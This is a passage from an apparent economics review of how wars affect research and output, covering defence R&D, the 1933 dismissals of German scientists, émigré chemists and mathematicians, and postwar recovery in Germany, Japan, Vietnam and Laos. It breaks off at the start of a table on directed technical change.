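The results for defence research are too imprecise to show whether it produces a gain or a loss. TFP rose for a few years after an increase in the defence research budget and later fell, though the fall was mostly not statistically significant. In one calculation that covered both defence and civilian research, plausible values for defence research ranged from a clear loss to a gain four times as large as the estimate for civilian research.

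### Private research

Defence research might also raise productivity indirectly, by leading companies to expand their own research. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied this with data on industries in the rich countries of the OECD and on individual French firms. Governments may fund industries that are about to do more research anyway, which would make the funding look more effective than it was. To avoid this, they used only the part of the change in government funding that they could predict from defence research, since defence budgets depend more on military priorities than on an industry's prospects.

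On average, 10 per cent more government funding led to 5 to 6 per cent more privately funded research in the same industry or firm, an effect called crowding in. For example, if a government spends $100 million on research in an industry and companies spend $400 million, an extra $10 million of public money would lead companies to spend $20 million to $24 million more. The same industry in other countries also did more research, and the additional private research raised productivity.

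### Why the findings differ

The three studies measure different things. The military build-ups that Antolin-Diaz and Surico study include spending on soldiers' pay, bases and weapons as well as research. Fieldhouse and Mertens look only at research budgets and control for past news of military build-ups, so they estimate what defence research adds once a build-up is under way. Their data begin in 1948, so they leave out the world wars, which account for much of the evidence for Antolin-Diaz and Surico's result.

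Moretti and colleagues compare industries and firms, so they can miss research that one industry loses when another gains, as in the earlier example of radio and textiles. Fieldhouse and Mertens use national totals, which include such losses.

The period a study covers may matter even more. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that the stock of private research rose by up to 85 cents for each dollar added to the stock of defence research, peaking after about five years, but later fell below its original path by a similar amount. A study of only the first years would therefore find crowding in, while a study of only the end of the fifteen years would find crowding out. Fieldhouse and Mertens add that the benefits of defence research may take longer than fifteen years to appear.

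Defence budgets also fund a different kind of research from civilian budgets. Up to 32 cents of each extra dollar in civilian research budgets went to basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a particular product in mind. When defence budgets rose, up to 66 cents of each extra dollar went to development, such as turning a known principle into a working missile. Other companies usually have less use for a missile design than for a discovery about materials. The government also often classifies military results, whereas NASA and the National Institutes of Health have offices that pass findings on to industry.

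The history of chips fits this explanation fairly well. The armed services did not classify the transistor, and they bought products that civilian firms could also use. Research on a submarine's nuclear missiles has fewer civilian uses. The average effect of defence research combines both kinds, so it may be close to zero even though some programmes were very valuable.

### The space race

The American effort to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon was civilian in name but grew out of the same rivalry. Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2025) examines whether it helped the places where NASA's contractors worked. Simply comparing places with and without contracts would be misleading, because NASA tended to choose capable firms, which might have grown anyway. Kantor and Whalley instead used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to work out which industries mattered for space, then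 identified the American counties that had specialised in those industries before the race began. The data cover 1947 to 1992 (American Economic Association, *Research Highlights Podcast*).

Research by NASA's contractors raised output, employment and investment in local space-related industries. Some of the workers came from elsewhere, but Kantor and Whalley conclude that the national effect was still similar to the local one. They judge the programme's economic effects modest overall and find no long-term gain in productivity.

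This seems to conflict with the large returns that Fieldhouse and Mertens found, since NASA provided much of their evidence. When they looked at NASA's budgets alone, TFP still rose by about 0.2 per cent, though later than for other civilian research. Kantor and Whalley's method compares counties, so it probably misses benefits that reached the whole country at about the same time, such as better weather forecasts from satellites. But the national figures may also include growth that had other causes, because NASA's budget had only one very large rise and fall, in the 1960s. The estimate for the Moon programme is therefore less certain than the result for civilian research as a whole.

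### Soviet science cities

The Soviet Union concentrated much of its military research in several dozen towns, now called science cities. Some were closed to outsiders and did not appear on maps. Planners chose the sites partly for military reasons, such as secrecy and distance from the borders. Helena Schweiger, Alexander Stepanov and Paolo Zacchia compared these towns with others that had been similar when the state founded the science cities. They found that the science cities still had more highly educated workers and produced more international patents decades later, even though the Russian government drastically cut research funding after 1991 and many scientists left.

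The science cities, like the American counties with wartime research contracts, show that concentrated research can change a place for a long time, but they do not show whether the whole country gained. Soviet growth slowed from the 1960s to the 1980s despite heavy spending on military research. The economy had many other problems, but the slowdown suggests that military research does little to raise general productivity when civilian firms cannot easily get the results and have little reason to use them.

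## Scientists killed, expelled or driven to emigrate

Many of the scientists who left Russian research after 1991 went abroad. Some sixty years earlier, Nazi Germany had driven out much of its scientific elite. Wars and political upheavals can move researchers between countries as well as between subjects. They also kill some researchers, whose future work is then lost to every country. The British physicist Henry Moseley, who used X-rays to put the chemical elements in order, died at Gallipoli in 1915, aged 27.

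The effect of emigration on world research is harder to calculate, because one country may gain from another's loss. Suppose a physicist who writes four papers a year flees abroad and writes three a year there, in a post that would otherwise have gone to a local physicist who writes two. If the local physicist leaves research, the first country loses four papers a year, the second gains one, and the world loses three. If a university creates a new post for the refugee instead, the second country gains three papers a year and the world loses one. If the refugee also attracts students who would never have taken up physics, the second country gains more, and the world may come out ahead.

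### The dismissals of 1933

On 7 April 1933, just over two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most university professors. One Jewish grandparent was enough for dismissal, so the law also applied to many Christians. It exempted people who had held their posts since August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. The government ended these exemptions in 1935, and after annexing Austria in 1938 it extended the dismissals to Austrian universities.

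German universities dismissed 1,111 people in 1933 and 1934, about 15 per cent of their researchers. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) puts the share at 13.6 per cent in physics, 13.1 per cent in chemistry and 18.3 per cent in mathematics. Jews made up about 0.7 per cent of the German population. Those who lost their posts included the physicist Albert Einstein and the mathematician John von Neumann.

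In mathematics, the loss was greater than the number of dismissals suggests. The dismissed professors were on average 43 years old, against 50 for those who stayed. They had written 31 per cent of the papers that German professors published in leading journals between 1925 and 1932, and their papers received 47 per cent of the citations. The dismissed physicists were also better than average, but the dismissed chemists were much like their colleagues.

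The losses were uneven across universities and disciplines. The University of Göttingen, one of the world's leading centres of mathematics, lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and 40 per cent of its physicists, but none of its chemists. The University of Munich lost no mathematicians. When the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert in 1934 how mathematics was doing in Göttingen, he replied, "There is really none any more." Replacements came slowly, partly because the states did not want to pay both a dismissed professor's pension and a successor's salary.

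This unevenness lets economists study what happens when a department suddenly loses its best people for reasons unrelated to its research, as Fabian Waldinger has done in several studies.

### Who got out

Most of the dismissed scientists left Germany quickly. Many went first to other European countries, where they often found only temporary jobs, and the largest group eventually reached the United States. British and American academics set up organisations to find them posts. Famous scientists often did not need this help, while older and less well-known ones struggled. Most of the few who stayed in Germany died in concentration camps or killed themselves.

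Personal contacts also affected who escaped. Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Persecution and Escape*, studied Jewish academics who lost their posts at different times. Those who knew more of the emigrants of 1933 and 1934 were more likely to emigrate themselves, and they tended to go where those contacts had gone. Recent contacts helped more than older ones. Through their professional networks, academics also passed on information that outsiders could not obtain.

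The refugees who reached a given country were not simply the best of those who wanted to come. American immigration rules, for example, kept many out. After the war began, applicants needed guarantees that included large cash deposits in American banks, and barely 10 per cent of the Jews on the waiting lists could meet the requirements.

### What German science lost

The departments lost both the research and the teaching of the people who left. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, followed 690 people who took doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938. He measured each department's quality by how often other researchers had cited its professors' papers from 1925 to 1932, so the measure changed only when a professor joined or left. He then used difference-in-differences to compare students before and after 1933 in departments that did and did not lose professors.

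The effects are large. The table gives the result of having professors one standard deviation better. (The standard deviation measures how widely a set of figures is spread. Typically about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average.)

| Outcome for the student | Average, all students | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
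| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
| Ever cited by other researchers | 30% | +16 points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

The dismissals did not lower the quality of every department. In Cologne and Kiel, for instance, the dismissed mathematicians had received fewer citations than their colleagues, so the average rose after they left. The results also hold when the sample excludes Jewish students, whose careers the Nazis disrupted directly. But because the study compares departments, it cannot measure how many good mathematicians Germany as a whole failed to train. Before 1933, talented students from weaker universities often moved to Göttingen or Berlin for their doctorates. After the dismissals, those two universities had much less to offer them.

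Waldinger found no sign that researchers did worse work after losing brilliant colleagues. He traced every physicist, chemist and mathematician at German universities from 1925 to 1938, and those in departments with many dismissals did no worse afterwards than those in departments with none. In the final version of the study, *Peer effects in science* (2012), he adds that even very good scientists had no effect on the output of colleagues in their own department.

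One reason may be that scientists seldom collaborated within their own university. Only about 4 per cent of physics papers in top journals had co-authors from the same university, and researchers exchanged ideas with distant colleagues by letter. In the 2009 version of Waldinger's paper, losing a co-author of average quality lowered a scientist's output by about 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry, wherever the co-author had worked. The effect was limited to collaborations from the previous four years. The published paper's abstract does not include this result, so it deserves less weight. But it fits research Waldinger cites on modern life scientists, in which the death of a prolific co-author lowered output by 5 to 10 per cent.

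### Lost scientists and bombed buildings

Allied bombers later destroyed many German university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares this damage with the loss of scientists. Losing 10 per cent of a department's scientists lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations at first, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

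The damage seems to have lasted because of hiring. Universities can replace professors as well as buildings, and the colleagues who stayed kept up their own output, but departments that had lost excellent scientists went on to appoint weaker ones. The damage was much worse where departments had lost stars, because successful scientists want to work where other successful scientists are.

*What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, describes a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment suffered a large and lasting fall in output. A department that loses a lecture hall can teach elsewhere, but a scientist who loses an instrument built over years for one line of work may have to abandon that work. The German result therefore holds for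 bomb damage to universities in the 1940s, and may understate the loss in fields that depend on very costly or unusual machines.

The dismissals clearly weakened German science, but it is less certain that they also explain why the United States took over the scientific lead. Waldinger notes that, in careful quantitative studies, the dismissals contributed only mildly to that shift.

### What American chemistry gained

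Several refugees, including Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, had central roles in the Manhattan Project. Their contribution is almost impossible to measure because much of the work was secret and they rarely patented it. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) therefore studies chemistry, where inventors patent much of what they find.

German and Austrian universities dismissed 93 chemists between 1933 and 1941, about 17 per cent of the total, and 26 of them found work in the United States. The study sorted American patents from 1920 to 1970 into technical fields and kept the 166 fields in which German or Austrian academic chemists had patented. The refugees had patented in 60 of these fields, and other German chemists in the remaining 106. Leaving out the refugees' own patents, American inventors took out these average numbers of patents a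 year in each field:

| Fields | Before 1933 | After 1933 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With refugees' patents | 149 | 287 | +138 |
| With only other Germans' patents | 218 | 249 | +30 |

The simple difference-in-differences estimate is about 108 patents a year. Moser and colleagues adjust for each field's age, foreign inventors' patents and agreements between companies to pool their patents, which lowers the estimate to 75 a year, or 31 per cent of the average in the other fields. The gap opened slowly and was widest in the 1950s and early 1960s.

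The refugees may have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. The fields they entered were about four years younger than the others, and young fields often grow faster. Moser and colleagues therefore looked at every field in which a dismissed chemist had patented before 1933, since those chemists had chosen their research in Germany without any thought of the American market after 1933. American patenting also rose more in these fields, and an estimate based on them puts the refugees' effect at 71 per cent.

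Moser and colleagues read the higher figure as a sign that the simple comparison understates the effect. Britain had first pick of the most famous scientists, and anti-Semitism kept some refugees out of the best American jobs. The chemical company Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, one of the founders of biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

When the same study's calculation allows for each field's own earlier trend, the estimates become much less precise, and many of the yearly effects are no longer statistically significant. The effect is also surprisingly large. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 fields comes to about 4,500 a year, although this counts patents that belong to several fields more than once. Only 13 of the 26 refugee professors took out American patents, 157 in total. The estimate may reflect a much larger group, because younger German Jewish chemists who were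 not yet professors worked in the same fields. The 31 per cent is therefore better read as the effect of the whole wave of refugee chemists than of 26 people.

The refugees drew new inventors into these fields rather than making the American chemists already there more productive. Most of the newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 fields. Some had worked with the refugees, and others with the refugees' co-inventors. Moser and colleagues conclude that total invention rose and that chemists did not merely move from one field to another. That is likely within chemistry but less certain for the economy as a whole, because some of the newcomers might otherwise have invented things outside these fields.

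### Soviet mathematicians and American jobs

The collapse of the Soviet Union led to what the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran call the largest sudden inflow of scientists and ideas into the United States since the Second World War. Over 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30 per cent of them settled in the United States, according to *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (NBER, 2012), a summary of Borjas and Doran's research. The Soviet state had largely isolated its mathematicians from the West, so they had developed their own specialities.

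Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared American mathematicians who worked on the same subjects as the Soviets with those who did not. The Americans whose work overlapped most became less productive after Soviet mathematicians arrived, although they should have gained most if newcomers mainly bring ideas. They were more likely to move to weaker universities or stop publishing, and less likely to write a paper of outstanding importance. The Soviet mathematicians' papers made up for the lost output, but there was no sign that American mathematics as a whole grew much.

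Borjas and Doran's explanation is that mathematicians were competing for things that were scarce in the short run, such as space in journals. For example, if a subject's journals and university posts can support only about 100 papers a year, and newly arrived Soviet mathematicians publish 20 of them, the Americans' output falls from 100 to 80. The total stays the same, although the new papers may be better than those they replaced.

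Neither this study nor the one on refugee chemists found that the newcomers made established American researchers more productive. Their overall results seem opposite because they differ in how many people entered the field. Companies could hire more chemists to work on promising new products, and patents, unlike journal articles, do not compete for a limited number of pages. Mathematicians depended mainly on university posts, which did not multiply when the Soviets arrived. The chemistry study also covers almost four decades after 1933, long enough for new people to train and enter the field. The largest gains came about twenty years after the refugees arrived, and gains that slow would be easy to miss in the first years after 1992.

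### Knowledge that travels with people

Soviet émigrés also made existing Soviet research better known in the United States. Close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved there in the 1990s, according to census estimates in *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge* (Ganguli 2014). The full study, *Immigration and Ideas* (Ganguli 2015), compared each émigré's Soviet-era papers with similar papers by other scientists, and found that American researchers cited the émigrés' papers more after the émigrés arrived. In a separate comparison of cities and scientific fields, citations to Soviet-era work rose where Russian scientists settled.

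When the authors arrived, American scientists learned of results that they could in principle have read already, because the papers had been in print for years. This complements Iaria and colleagues' finding that scientists cited enemy research far less during the First World War, after the journals stopped arriving. Publication may not be enough to spread a result widely if the author is far away and hard to contact.

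Ganguli's result is also compatible with the mathematicians' losses, because the Russian émigrés both brought useful ideas and competed with Americans for jobs. More citations do not show that Americans made more discoveries as a result. Borjas and Doran, in *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, reviewed their own work on both effects and found little evidence that existing American scientists became more productive.

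### Loss, gain and the world total

None of these studies adds up the whole account. Each one compares groups within a single country or follows particular people:

| Study | What it compares | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Waldinger, doctoral students | German departments that lost more or fewer professors | Part of the loss to the sending country |
| Waldinger, bombs and dismissals | German departments that lost scientists or buildings | Part of the loss to the sending country, including its duration |
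| Becker and colleagues | Dismissed academics with more or fewer contacts abroad | Who moved, and where |
| Moser and colleagues | US chemical fields with and without refugees | Gain to the receiving country, in some fields compared with others |
| Borjas and Doran | US mathematicians with more or less Soviet competition | Effect on established researchers, and roughly on total output |
| Ganguli | US citations to émigrés' older papers and to similar papers | Spread of existing knowledge to the receiving country |

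Subtracting the German loss from the American gain would not give a world total, because the studies cover different subjects and years and use measures, such as patents and papers, that have no common unit. The studies of Germany also compare departments with each other, as the studies of wartime research contracts compared places, so a good professor who chose one German university over another could widen the gap without any loss to Germany.

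The effect on world research also depends on the comparison. The dismissals almost certainly reduced total research for some years compared with a world in which the Nazis had left the universities alone. They interrupted careers, broke up the scientific community at Göttingen, and led to the deaths of scientists who could not escape. But once the dismissals had happened, each refugee another country admitted was close to a pure gain for science, because those who stayed in Germany could no longer use university laboratories. Similarly, the emigration of Soviet mathematicians added little to American output, but some of them might have given up mathematics if they had stayed in Russia after research funding was cut.

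### Ukraine and Russia since 2022

Ganguli and Waldinger found in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists published about 10 per cent fewer papers after Russia's invasion. About 5 per cent of the most prolific scientists were publishing under a foreign affiliation, and 22 per cent of the top universities had suffered physical destruction. Joint work with Russian scientists had fallen by more than 40 per cent.

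These figures date from early in the war and probably understate the eventual loss. A paper can take a year or more to write and publish, so some of the papers counted reported work from before the invasion. A scientist who has fled may also still publish under a Ukrainian address. A survey of Ukrainian scientists led by the economist Gaétan de Rassenfosse in autumn 2022 found that nearly a fifth had already left the country.

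If Ukraine follows the German pattern, the departure of leading scientists will matter more in the long run than the damaged buildings. Ukraine may fare better, because Germany's refugees had lost their posts for good and could hardly work with colleagues at home, while Ukrainians abroad can teach and collaborate online, and their universities want them back. Ukraine has also kept many researchers in the country by barring most men of military age from leaving, but some of them are in the army and others have little time for science.

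Russia has also lost scientists since it invaded Ukraine. In early 2024 the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe used an international register of researchers to estimate that at least 2,500 had left. Registration is voluntary and many researchers do not keep their entries up to date, so the real number could be much higher. Those who remain are more isolated. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024, which cut off several hundred Russian-affiliated scientists from its experiments.

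### Scientists leaving the United States since 2025

In 2025 the United States, which gained most from the earlier migrations, began to worry about losing scientists. The Trump administration cancelled many research grants, proposed deep cuts to science agencies and tightened immigration rules. In a poll by the journal *Nature* that March, about three-quarters of the roughly 1,600 respondents said they were considering leaving the country. The journal also found that scientists in the United States sent 32 per cent more applications for jobs abroad through its recruitment site in the first three months of 2025 than a year earlier. European governments and universities responded with money to attract them, including €500 million from the European Union for 2025 to 2027.

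Those figures measure interest in leaving rather than departures. People who are angry or worried are more likely to answer such a poll, and many who consider emigrating never do. Applications may also rise because there are fewer jobs at home. Unlike the German professors of 1933, most of these researchers could choose to stay, so a foreign university would have to offer a post and laboratory comparable to what they already had to attract them.

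This history suggests that young researchers and new arrivals deserve at least as much attention as famous professors who leave. American chemistry gained after 1933 mainly through people who were new to the field, and German mathematics lost much of its strength because the best professors were no longer there to teach students. The number of new international students at American universities fell by 17 per cent in autumn 2025, according to the Institute of International Education. That figure covers all subjects and levels, so it is only a rough guide to the supply of future scientists. If fewer doctoral students come, the effect on research may take a decade or more to appear, and some of those who stay away will do their work in other countries.

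## Destroyed capital and recovery after war

War also destroys factories, bridges and houses, and countries have usually replaced these faster than they replaced lost researchers. Some defeated countries then grew quickly, with West German output rising by nearly 8 per cent a year in the 1950s and Japan's rising even faster in the 1960s. The simplest theory of economic growth suggests this happened because an economy that has lost capital but kept its skills and knowledge grows quickly while it returns to where it was. Some people have instead concluded that bombing helped both countries by clearing away old machines.

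### A simple growth model

In the model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956, output depends on capital, labour and TFP. People save a fixed share of output and invest it, while some of the existing capital wears out each year:

output = TFP × capital^0.3 × labour^0.7

next year's capital = this year's capital + saving − wear

Capital stops growing when saving is only enough to replace what wears out. Suppose a country has reached that point with capital of 300 and output of 100. It saves 18 per cent of its output, and 6 per cent of its capital wears out each year, so saving and wear are both 18. A war then destroys half the capital but kills nobody.

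Output falls to 81 rather than 50, because the same workers use the remaining machines more fully. Saving drops to 14.6, but wear drops further, to 9, so capital begins to grow again:

| Time | Capital | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 300 | 100 |
| Just after it | 150 | 81 |
| 1 year later | 156 | 82 |
| 10 years later | 199 | 88 |
| 20 years later | 232 | 93 |

Output grows by 1.1 per cent in the first year, in a country that was not growing before the war, and then more slowly as it approaches 100. It does not pass 100, because TFP has not changed. Progress at the technological frontier would require a better method, and nobody in this country has found one. Real countries can rebuild faster, because the higher return on extra capital, which rises from 10 to 16 per cent in the example, would attract investment from regions and countries that the war had spared.

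Recovery can be even faster if the factories survive but stand idle for lack of coal. Output may then halve and return to its earlier level within a few years, with little new investment. As in a slump, measured TFP would fall sharply and then rebound.

Recovery is not guaranteed, however. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, add a minimum that people must consume to survive. If that minimum is 75 in the example, people can save only about 6 of the 81 they produce after the war, too little to replace the 9 that wears out. Capital then shrinks and the country becomes poorer every year, which economists call a poverty trap.

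### Bombed cities in Japan

*Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) tested whether wartime destruction had lasting effects by comparing 303 Japanese cities. American bombers burned down large parts of some of them, while Kyoto escaped almost untouched and much of the north was out of range. Davis and Weinstein compared each city's population growth from 1940 to 1947 with its growth after 1947, using deaths and destroyed buildings per head to isolate the part of the wartime population change that came from bombing.

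Bombed cities grew faster than the others after 1947, and the typical bombed city had regained its former size relative to other cities by 1960. After allowing for each city's prewar growth rate, the recovery was about three-quarters complete by 1960 and complete by 1965. Government money for rebuilding contributed little. In the four worst-hit cities, it accounted for less than one percentage point of population growth, which ranged from 55 to 96 per cent between 1947 and 1960.

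Much of this growth could have come from people returning home. That explanation is weaker for Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb immediately killed about a fifth of the population. Yet Hiroshima, like Nagasaki, returned to its pre-war growth trend. *The economic dynamics of city structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) found that the pattern of activity within Hiroshima recovered within five years. Davis and Weinstein's follow-up study, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, found that a bombed city typically regained its share of Japanese manufacturing and even the specific industries it had before.

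Like other comparisons between places, these studies do not show how much poorer the bombing made Japan as a whole.

### Bombed districts in Vietnam

Vietnam was far poorer than Japan, so a poverty trap was more likely there. The United States dropped at least three times as many tons of bombs on Indochina as its air forces had used in the Second World War. About 70 per cent of the bombs, missiles and rockets that hit Vietnam fell on a tenth of its districts. In Quang Tri province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing.

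Miguel and Roland compared 584 Vietnamese districts. American commanders may have chosen targets partly by how poor or remote they were, so they use a district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam, as an instrument for bombing. Foreign powers had settled on that line in 1954 for diplomatic reasons, and the heaviest bombing later fell near it. Miguel and Roland estimate that a district with average bombing had a poverty rate in 1999 only 0.8 percentage points higher than a district with none, when the national rate was about 41 per cent. The plausible range runs from 1.9 points lower to 3.5 points higher.

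In household spending data, heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in 1992–93, though the difference is not statistically significant. Their spending per head then grew about one percentage point a year faster than elsewhere, and by 2002 they had caught up. The size of the initial loss is unknown because there are no good local figures for the 1970s and 1980s. Miguel and Roland (2023) later corrected their data, which had placed the districts about two degrees too far north, and the estimates changed only modestly.

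Private saving was only part of the recovery. The Vietnamese state invested more in heavily bombed provinces in the early 1980s, and by 1999 households there were more likely to have electricity. The comparison between districts also doesn't show what the war cost the whole country. In 2005 income per head was about $3,300 in Vietnam, $8,700 in Thailand and $16,500 in Malaysia. Other differences between these countries matter too, but the gap is consistent with a large national loss.

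### Old machines and new ones

The claim that bombing modernised industry has some basis in theory. If the machines that replace destroyed ones are better, a bombed region could eventually overtake one that was not bombed. Miguel and Roland cite work by Gilchrist and Williams, who argue that a model in which newer machines are better fits the recovery of Germany and Japan more closely than the standard model does.

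A newer machine does not always make its owner better off. Suppose an old machine makes goods worth 100 a year and costs 80 a year to run. A new one would make the same goods but cost 65 a year to run, plus 25 a year to pay for the machine. The firm keeps the old machine because it earns 20 a year instead of 10. If a bomb destroys it, the firm buys the new one and may well produce more per hour worked, but it earns 10 a year less. Bombing could leave the firm better off only if something had been stopping it from replacing machines already worth replacing.

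In West Germany, bombs destroyed few machines. Vonyó (2018), in *The Audit of Defeat*, cites estimates that bombing and ground fighting destroyed 17.4 per cent of industrial capital and seriously damaged only 6.5 per cent of machinery and equipment. Allied bombers did more damage to housing and railways. The Allies then dismantled factories as reparations, but this affected only about 4 per cent of the capital stock. These losses were small compared with Germany's investment in armaments and heavy industry, which had raised industrial capital by 75 per cent between 1936 and 1943. *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008) reports that industrial capacity in 1948 was still 13 per cent above its 1936 level.

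German machines were younger on average after the war, but mainly because firms had bought so many during the armaments boom. The car industry also fits poorly with the idea that firms gained from replacing destroyed equipment. Opel, the market leader until 1939, suffered more damage than Ford or Volkswagen and never regained its position. Volkswagen kept nearly all its recently installed equipment and prospered. Politics also played a part, since the American authorities sent some of Opel's surviving plant to the Soviet Union, while the British helped Volkswagen restart.

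Japan lost more than Germany. Its government estimated after the war that it had lost about a quarter of its national wealth and a third of its industrial machinery, which left total wealth at roughly its 1935 level. As in Germany, the losses largely cancelled what the country had built up while preparing for war and fighting it. Replacing lost machinery may have mattered more in Japan because more was destroyed, but two-thirds of the country's machinery survived.

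### Recovery and catch-up

If West German factories were largely intact, lost capital cannot explain why output in 1948 was only 64 per cent of its 1938 level. Eichengreen and Ritschl calculate that TFP fell by 69 per cent between 1944 and 1946, compared with 12 per cent in Britain, which is far more than a loss of technical knowledge could explain. Bombing had cut the railways and waterways that carried coal from the mines to factories and power stations, and West German coal production in 1947 was only about half its pre-war level. Vonyó (2012), in *The bombing of Germany*, found that the destruction of urban homes also left city industries short of workers, so factories ran below capacity.

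As people removed these obstacles, TFP rose by 15 to 20 per cent a year between 1946 and 1950. Eichengreen and Ritschl think that much of the faster growth of the 1950s was a continuation of this rebound. In that decade capital grew by 6 per cent a year and output by nearly 8 per cent. With a weight of one-third, capital explains only about 2 points of the growth in output. If rebuilding capital had been the main cause, capital per worker would have grown three times as fast as output per worker.

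West Germany was catching up with richer countries as well as recovering its own earlier position. German output per hour had never reached 75 per cent of Britain's before 1950, but it matched Britain's in the 1960s. Some economists, including Peter Temin, put more weight on catch-up, especially on the movement of workers from small farms into industry. Mancur Olson argued that defeat had broken up the cartels and interest groups that held Germany back. Eichengreen and Ritschl found little support for Olson's view, because collective bargaining and much of the regulation of the 1930s survived or soon returned. Economists still disagree about how much of the growth was recovery and how much was catch-up, but neither required inventing methods that were new to the world.

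For Japan, catch-up probably accounts for more of the total, because its fastest growth came after it had recovered. In 1956 the government declared in its annual economic report that the post-war period was over and that further growth would have to come from modernisation. Output then grew by around 9 or 10 per cent a year until the early 1970s. Much of the modernisation consisted of adopting foreign methods. Steelmakers, for example, began using the oxygen furnace in 1957, five years after an Austrian firm had first run one commercially. By then they had long since replaced what the war destroyed and were mostly adding capacity.

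### What wars cost in output

Japan and West Germany are famous because their recoveries were unusually strong. The long-run data of Federle and colleagues better show the typical case. The researchers define a war of average intensity as one in which the dead, wounded, missing and captured equal 2 per cent of the pre-war population of the country where the fighting takes place. In such a war, that country's output falls by almost 10 per cent, with the deepest loss about four years after the war begins. Output is still about 5 per cent below trend after eight years and takes about 12 years to recover fully, although the average war lasts only three. Earlier drafts reported larger losses because they covered different wars. A 2024 draft on wars between states put the loss at 20 per cent, and a draft on large wars between states put it at 30 per cent.

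As in Germany, lost capital explains little of the fall in output. The capital stock drops by a little over 4 per cent within eight years, partly because people invest less. In the growth model, a 4 per cent loss of capital lowers output by only about 1.2 per cent. Most of the fall therefore comes from fewer people working and from disruption, which is measured as lower TFP.

Countries that take no part in the war can lose output too. If a country had been importing goods worth 3 per cent of its GDP from the war zone, its output falls by about 2 per cent. The country at war produces less and so exports less, which raises prices and lowers production in the countries that buy from it. Countries that neither border the war zone nor trade much with it are largely unaffected. Winners also lose output if the fighting is on their own soil, though less than losers do.

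### When recovery fails

The growth model assumes that workers survive the war, but many in Eastern Europe did not survive the Second World War. Some 40 million Eastern Europeans died, according to a VoxEU column by Vonyó, and the populations of Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union were each 10 to 20 per cent lower in 1950 than in 1939. West Germany's population grew from 39 million to almost 48 million over the same period because millions of expelled Germans and refugees arrived. When a war kills workers, each survivor has more capital, so investment has a smaller shortage of machines to fill. The murder of the Jews, the expulsion of Germans and the flight of the middle class also left many firms without owners, managers or skilled staff. Vonyó argues that these losses, and the low investment that followed, held Eastern Europe back more than socialism did. Similarly, science departments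 at German universities recovered from bombing but not from the dismissal of staff.

Recovery also depends on institutions. A 2004 study by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, described in Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, found that West German cities bombed by the Allies regained their populations much as Japanese cities had, but bombed East German cities did not. East Germany came under central planning after the war. It also lost more of its factories to Soviet reparations, so institutions may not explain the whole difference. Federle and colleagues found that judicial independence, fair elections and press freedom all decline for years in countries where wars take place, which may help explain why the average recovery is so slow.

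Repeated destruction can undo a recovery before it is complete. If a second war destroys half the invented country's capital after ten years, output falls from 88 to 72, lower than after the first war. Expecting further losses also does harm. West German firms that expected the Allies to dismantle their plants had little reason to invest or even repair them, and Vonyó cites an estimate that this alone cut industrial capital by almost 3 per cent between 1945 and 1948.

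The United States bombed Laos from 1964 to 1973, and many unexploded bombs are still in the ground. In *Collateral Damage*, Valencia Caicedo and Riaño (2024) found that heavily bombed regions were still poorer almost fifty years later, with GDP per head 7.1 per cent lower for each additional standard deviation of bombing. In the working-paper version, they also reported that bombed areas were growing more slowly than the rest, whereas in Vietnam in the 1990s bombed areas grew faster. Vietnam had unexploded bombs too, but injuries from them fell rapidly in the 1980s and 1990s, and the state directed investment to the provinces that had suffered most.

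## Shortages and blocked trade as a spur to substitutes

War can cut a country's factories off from their materials even when it leaves the factories standing. Blockades and enemy conquests have stopped supplies of cotton, yarn, chemicals and rubber, and each time people have looked for replacements. Sometimes they had to invent something, but more often they had to learn to make what foreigners already made.

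### The theory of directed technical change

The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive relative to another, people invent ways to use less of it. Later economists, especially Daron Acemoglu, developed this into the theory of directed technical change, in which prices and market sizes influence which technologies people invent.

Suppose cotton mills can spin American or Indian cotton, and a war makes American cotton scarce. Cloth made from American cotton now sells for more, so a machine that gets more cloth out of American cotton becomes more valuable (the price effect). But mills now use far more Indian cotton relative to American, so a machine designed for Indian cotton has more potential customers. This market-size effect encourages inventors to work on machines for Indian cotton instead.

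The outcome depends on how easily buyers switch, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that when the relative price of one input falls by 1 per cent, buyers use about 2 per cent more of it relative to the other. In the theory, invention follows spending. The table shows what happens when the supply of Indian cotton doubles relative to American cotton, with the pre-war price and spending ratios both set at 1:

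| Elasticity | Relative price of Indian cotton at first | Relative spending on Indian cotton at first | Relative price once inventors have responded |
|---|---|---|---|
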